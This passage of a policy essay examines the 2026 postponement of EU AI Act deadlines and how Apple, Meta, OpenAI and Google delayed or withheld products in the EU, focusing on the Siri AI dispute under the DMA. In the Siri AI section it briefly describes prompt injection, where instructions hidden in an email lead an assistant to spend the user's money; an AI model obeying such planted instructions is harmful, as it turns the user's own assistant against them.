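De Graaf had said in 2023 that investors dislike changing conditions, but in 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. Its institutions agreed on the amendments on 7 May, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). On 29 June, EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval, less than five weeks before the main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The amendments are the AI part of the Digital Omnibus. They produced the following timetable, most of which appears in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

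| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring and seven other practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure by chatbots | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
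| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as résumé screening | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The reason for the delay weakens the certainty argument more than the delay itself does. The Act describes in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the others are still in development. If the original date had stood, the maker of a résumé screener would have faced binding duties without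 an official way of knowing how to meet them.

Industry therefore wanted the postponement. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE cited missing standards and guidance as grounds for it in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026). The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk rules start once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Lawmakers improved on this by setting fixed dates, which companies can plan for.

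But companies that trusted the EU's deadline and spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained nothing over those that waited, which gives companies a reason to wait next time. The standards could be late again, and a second postponement is easier to imagine after the first. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, based on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, proposes ways to achieve legal certainty, which suggests that the Act had not yet provided it.

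In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only gained itself time while avoiding the real issue. On this view, the high-risk duties themselves are excessive, so a later date only postpones the damage. Raposo is right that a delay does not improve a bad rule, but "cosmetic" seems too strong, since sixteen more months to prepare are worth real money to a small company.

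Makers of general-purpose models got no such reprieve. The Commission can now enforce their duties, with fines if necessary, and the code of practice makes the requirements fairly clear. These companies still lack full legal certainty. The Commission presents the code as comparable to a standard, but following it does not bring the same legal presumption of compliance, and as of October the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write standards for these models.

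The postponement also leaves the trust argument untested. Employers and job applicants have more reason to want assurance about a résumé screener than about a spam filter or a chatbot, but the Act won't provide it until December 2027. Even then, it will reassure buyers only if they believe someone checks compliance. According to Uuk, the Commission was already facing criticism in October 2026 for enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

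## 2023 to 2026: companies that threaten to leave or hold back products

In about early 2023, before the duties in the DSA or DMA applied to any of the largest companies, de Graaf told EU Cyber Direct, "Because the EU is very important for them, they will comply."

He didn't explain his reasoning, but it is easy to infer. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them well off. A company that left would immediately lose its customers there to rivals, and probably wouldn't win them back. Complying is expensive too, but for a company of that size it almost certainly costs less than leaving. The European Commission reasons similarly in its *EU Citizens Q&A*, a page for the public. Asked what happens if companies retaliate, it answers that the EU market is "large and resilient".

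De Graaf's prediction would fail if a large company left the EU, or stayed and ignored the law. The Commission's fines against Apple and Meta show that compliance has been incomplete, but both companies have changed their products to meet the DMA. A company that stays but withholds a product from the EU is harder to classify, because withholding it breaks no law. The prediction can therefore come true even if Europeans get fewer products.

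There is no known public statement by de Graaf about products that Apple, Meta, OpenAI or Google held back, though he may have answered questions about them at one of his many talks. The replies to Apple below are Brussels' official position, not his words.

### From Altman's threat to Llama 4

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He worried that the draft might class models like GPT-4 as high risk. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, replied that there was "no point in attempting blackmail". On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

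Altman had asked the US Senate to regulate AI only eight days before the warning, which fits de Graaf's impression that chief executives are comfortable with regulation, at least in general. OpenAI also got much of what it wanted, since the final Act does not class general-purpose models as high risk in themselves. France, Germany and Italy had also pressed for lighter treatment of these models, so the threat probably had little effect on the outcome.

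Google and Meta held back products in 2023 without threatening to leave. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May but did not release it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information under the GDPR. Meta launched its social network Threads in July but delayed its EU release until December, blaming the complexity of upcoming EU laws.

Apple announced its first big delay on 21 June 2024, when it said it would probably not bring three features to the EU that year, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch* (2024). The most important was Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools. Apple said the DMA's interoperability rules could force it to weaken users' privacy and security.

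Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, gave the Commission's best-known reply at a conference in Brussels. She called Apple's announcement a "stunning, open declaration" that this was "another way of disabling competition where they have a stronghold already", as quoted by Macfarlanes, a London law firm. In a calmer written statement, the Commission described the EU as "an attractive market of 450mn potential users" and said gatekeepers were welcome if they followed the rules.

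Apple Intelligence came to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones around the start of April 2025. European Mac users did not have to wait, because, as Fortune (2024) explained, the DMA's duties cover only the Apple platforms that the Commission has designated. The technology writer M.G. Siegler pointed out in 2024 that Apple was risking little, since the features would be in English only at first and many would not arrive until the following year. The update that brought them to EU iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so the delay of about five months mainly affected people who would have used the features in English.

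In July 2024 Meta said it would release a multimodal Llama model, which can interpret images as well as text, but not in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The obstacle was the GDPR, because Meta wanted to train its models on Europeans' public posts and had just paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request. But Meta still intended to release the model in Britain, where the privacy law is almost the same, so its complaint was mainly about legal certainty, or how regulators would interpret the rules. When the models came out that September, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU. They could still use the text-only versions, and products that others had built on the multimodal ones.

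OpenAI released a more natural voice mode for ChatGPT on 24 September 2024 and brought it to the EU about four weeks later. It does not seem to have named a law as the reason for the delay. Privacy law or general caution is a better guess than the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which some users suspected. That ban did not apply until February 2025, and OpenAI had also left out Britain and Switzerland, where the Act does not apply.

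Meta's Llama 4, released on 5 April 2025, had the same licence exclusion as the earlier multimodal models. This time the exclusion covered the whole release, because every Llama 4 model could process images. A month later the Irish regulator allowed Meta to begin training on Europeans' public posts. That removed much of the original obstacle, but Meta seems not to have changed the licence.

| Case | Law the company cited | Delay in the EU | Outcome by late 2026 |
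|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's warning, May 2023 | Draft AI Act | None | Altman withdrew it after two days |
| Apple Intelligence, June 2024 | DMA | About five months on iPhones | Arrived around 1 April 2025 |
| Multimodal Llama, July 2024 | None by name; GDPR in practice | No release | Licence excluded EU developers |
| ChatGPT voice mode, September 2024 | None, apparently | About four weeks | Arrived in October 2024 |
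| Llama 4, April 2025 | None in the licence | No release | Exclusion apparently still in place |
| Live Translation on AirPods, September 2025 | DMA | About three months | Arrived in December 2025 |
| Siri AI, June 2026 | DMA | Since 14 September 2026 | Still missing from iPhones in early November |

Only Altman's warning clearly concerned the AI Act, and OpenAI did not withhold any products because of it. Apple's delays were all because of the DMA, and Meta's decision in July 2024 was because of the GDPR. The missing products that people cite as evidence against the AI Act are therefore mostly the result of other laws. The Act may still have contributed to Meta's caution over Llama 4, since its duties for general-purpose models were due to take effect four months later.

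### The dispute over Siri AI

Apple presented Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, on 8 June 2026. It announced the same day, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with that year's new software. Apple Watches would not get it either, because they need a paired iPhone with Siri AI. Macs and Vision Pro headsets would get it, because the Commission has not designated their operating systems under the DMA.

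The dispute concerns Article 6(7) of the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the same operating system features that its own services use. Suppose Siri AI can find a flight confirmation in a user's email and send the arrival time to a friend. If the user consents, an assistant from another company, such as France's Mistral, must be able to do that too. Apple may take measures to protect the integrity of its system, but it must justify them, and they must be "strictly necessary and proportionate".

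Apple called the regulators' reading of this duty "extreme". It said they wanted any AI system to have "nearly unlimited access" to the device, including the ability to send messages and make purchases without the user's ongoing control. The danger is real, because an attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an assistant that reads the email may follow them. If the assistant can make purchases, the attacker could use it to spend the user's money. Siri AI has the same weakness, but Apple can fix it there and not in Mistral's assistant.

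Apple's solution was an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants would use the phone's features. It proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave the official reply the next day. He said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA stops the company from introducing new products, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, which the Commission could not grant, just as a police officer cannot exempt a driver from the speed limit. Euronews (2026) reported that he also said Apple had failed to develop solutions that met the EU's privacy and security standards. That is hard to reconcile with Apple's claim that Brussels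 wanted access without the essential protections.

Much of this dispute is about what to call a plan that would have given Siri AI features other assistants lacked for up to 18 months. Apple called it a gradual roll-out and the Commission called it an exemption, and both descriptions are fair. The more serious disagreement is whether the finished intermediary would have satisfied the law. Apple says it would have offered the same capabilities safely, while the Commission says Apple made no concrete proposal that complied. Outsiders can't check, because the Commission's competition department refused a request for the correspondence, filed as *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*.

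The Commission had a good reason to refuse an 18-month delay. People get used to an assistant, and it becomes more useful as it learns about them, so a competitor that arrived in 2028 might find few iPhone owners willing to switch. But the Commission's refusal to allow any delay is harder to defend, because in March 2025 it had given Apple until 2026 to open some existing iPhone features to other companies' devices. A shorter phase-in with binding deadlines might have protected competition nearly as well and got Siri AI to Europeans sooner.

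The European Commission's treatment of Google also gives Apple some grounds for complaint. Google was already offering its Gemini assistant on phones in the EU when the Commission opened its Android proceedings in January 2026. In April the Commission published draft measures that would let competing assistants send an email or order food through the user's apps, and it has since adopted a decision. Google could offer its assistant while its competitors waited for equal access, which is roughly what Apple had asked to do. But Gemini's presence also shows that a company can offer an assistant in Europe despite the duty. The German technology site mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) argues that Apple could also have launched Siri AI without some of the extras, as Google does with Gemini.

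Apple's record makes its security argument less convincing. According to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026), the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for open systems, reported in March 2026 that outside developers had made 56 formal interoperability requests under the DMA and that none had led Apple to build a new solution. Some requests may have been unreasonable, but zero out of 56 suggests that Apple opens its systems only when the Commission forces it to.

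The two sides have since become friendlier but have not reached a deal. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Commissioner Virkkunen held a video call on 30 June, which an EU spokesperson described as a "constructive exchange". Apple released the new iPhone software on 14 September, without Siri AI in the EU. In October it announced HomeView, a home tablet with a speaker, which it said it would not sell in the EU. AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026) describes this as the first time the dispute has affected Apple's hardware.

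Apple said in its small print that day that it was working constructively with the EU, though in June it had accused regulators of refusing to work constructively. By 2 November, mobiFlip was reporting second-hand that the outlook was "optimistic". mobiFlip guesses that Siri AI will reach EU iPhones in spring 2027, but neither Apple nor the Commission has given a date.

### Leaving, delaying and bargaining

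De Graaf was right that the big companies would stay. Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI all still do business in the EU, and the only explicit threat to leave lasted two days.

The reasoning behind his prediction works less well for single features. If OpenAI left Europe, its customers could quickly switch to Gemini or Mistral. But when Apple leaves Siri AI off European iPhones, no other company can offer an equivalent on those phones. The duty to share covers features that Apple's own services use, so as long as Siri AI is absent, companies that make other assistants can't demand the same access. A dissatisfied customer has to buy a different phone. Apple therefore loses much less by holding back a feature than it would by leaving the market.

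This gives some support to Vestager's remark. Withholding Siri AI keeps other assistants out of the deepest parts of the iPhone, even if it seems odd to accuse a company of disabling competition by declining to compete. Apple also loses sales because Europeans can't buy a HomeView, so the delay is unlikely to be only a lobbying stunt. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, denied that the delay was "punitive", according to Gadget Hacks. mobiFlip suspects that Siri AI was unfinished and that Apple used the EU as an excuse. That could explain a missing German version, but not why Apple would offer Siri AI on Macs in Ireland and withhold it from iPhones there.

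The delays are stronger evidence that EU law limits Europeans' access to new products than that it stifles invention. Apple developed Siri AI and Meta developed Llama 4 despite EU law, but Europeans got them late or not at all. A delayed launch doesn't show whether the DMA discourages future inventions.

European developers have a better claim that the delays hold back innovation. Apple doesn't let developers in the EU test or use the new Siri AI features in their iPhone apps, so a startup in Lyon will begin months behind one in London. Meta's licence prevents a Berlin company from building on Llama 4, but that company can use open models from Mistral or Chinese developers instead. It has probably lost less than the Lyon startup, which has no other way to reach the same iPhone features.

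For ordinary users, the delays so far have ranged from a few weeks for a voice mode to an unknown length for Siri AI. De Graaf had hoped that the DSA and DMA would instead give Europeans benefits that Americans lacked, and he told EU Cyber Direct that this might put American agencies under pressure to act. If Apple opens the iPhone to other assistants only in the EU, Europeans could still gain a choice that Americans do not have.

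It is hard to tell whether a company that holds back a product is bargaining or faces a real obstacle. In September 2025 Apple called for the repeal of the DMA. Apple (2025) told European users that same month that the law required "a lot of engineering work" and had delayed Live Translation, which translates conversations through AirPods. According to Fortune (2025), Regnier replied that nothing in the DMA required companies to lower their privacy or security standards. The EU did not repeal the law, and Apple launched the feature there that December. The engineering may well have been difficult, but Apple finished it in about three more months.
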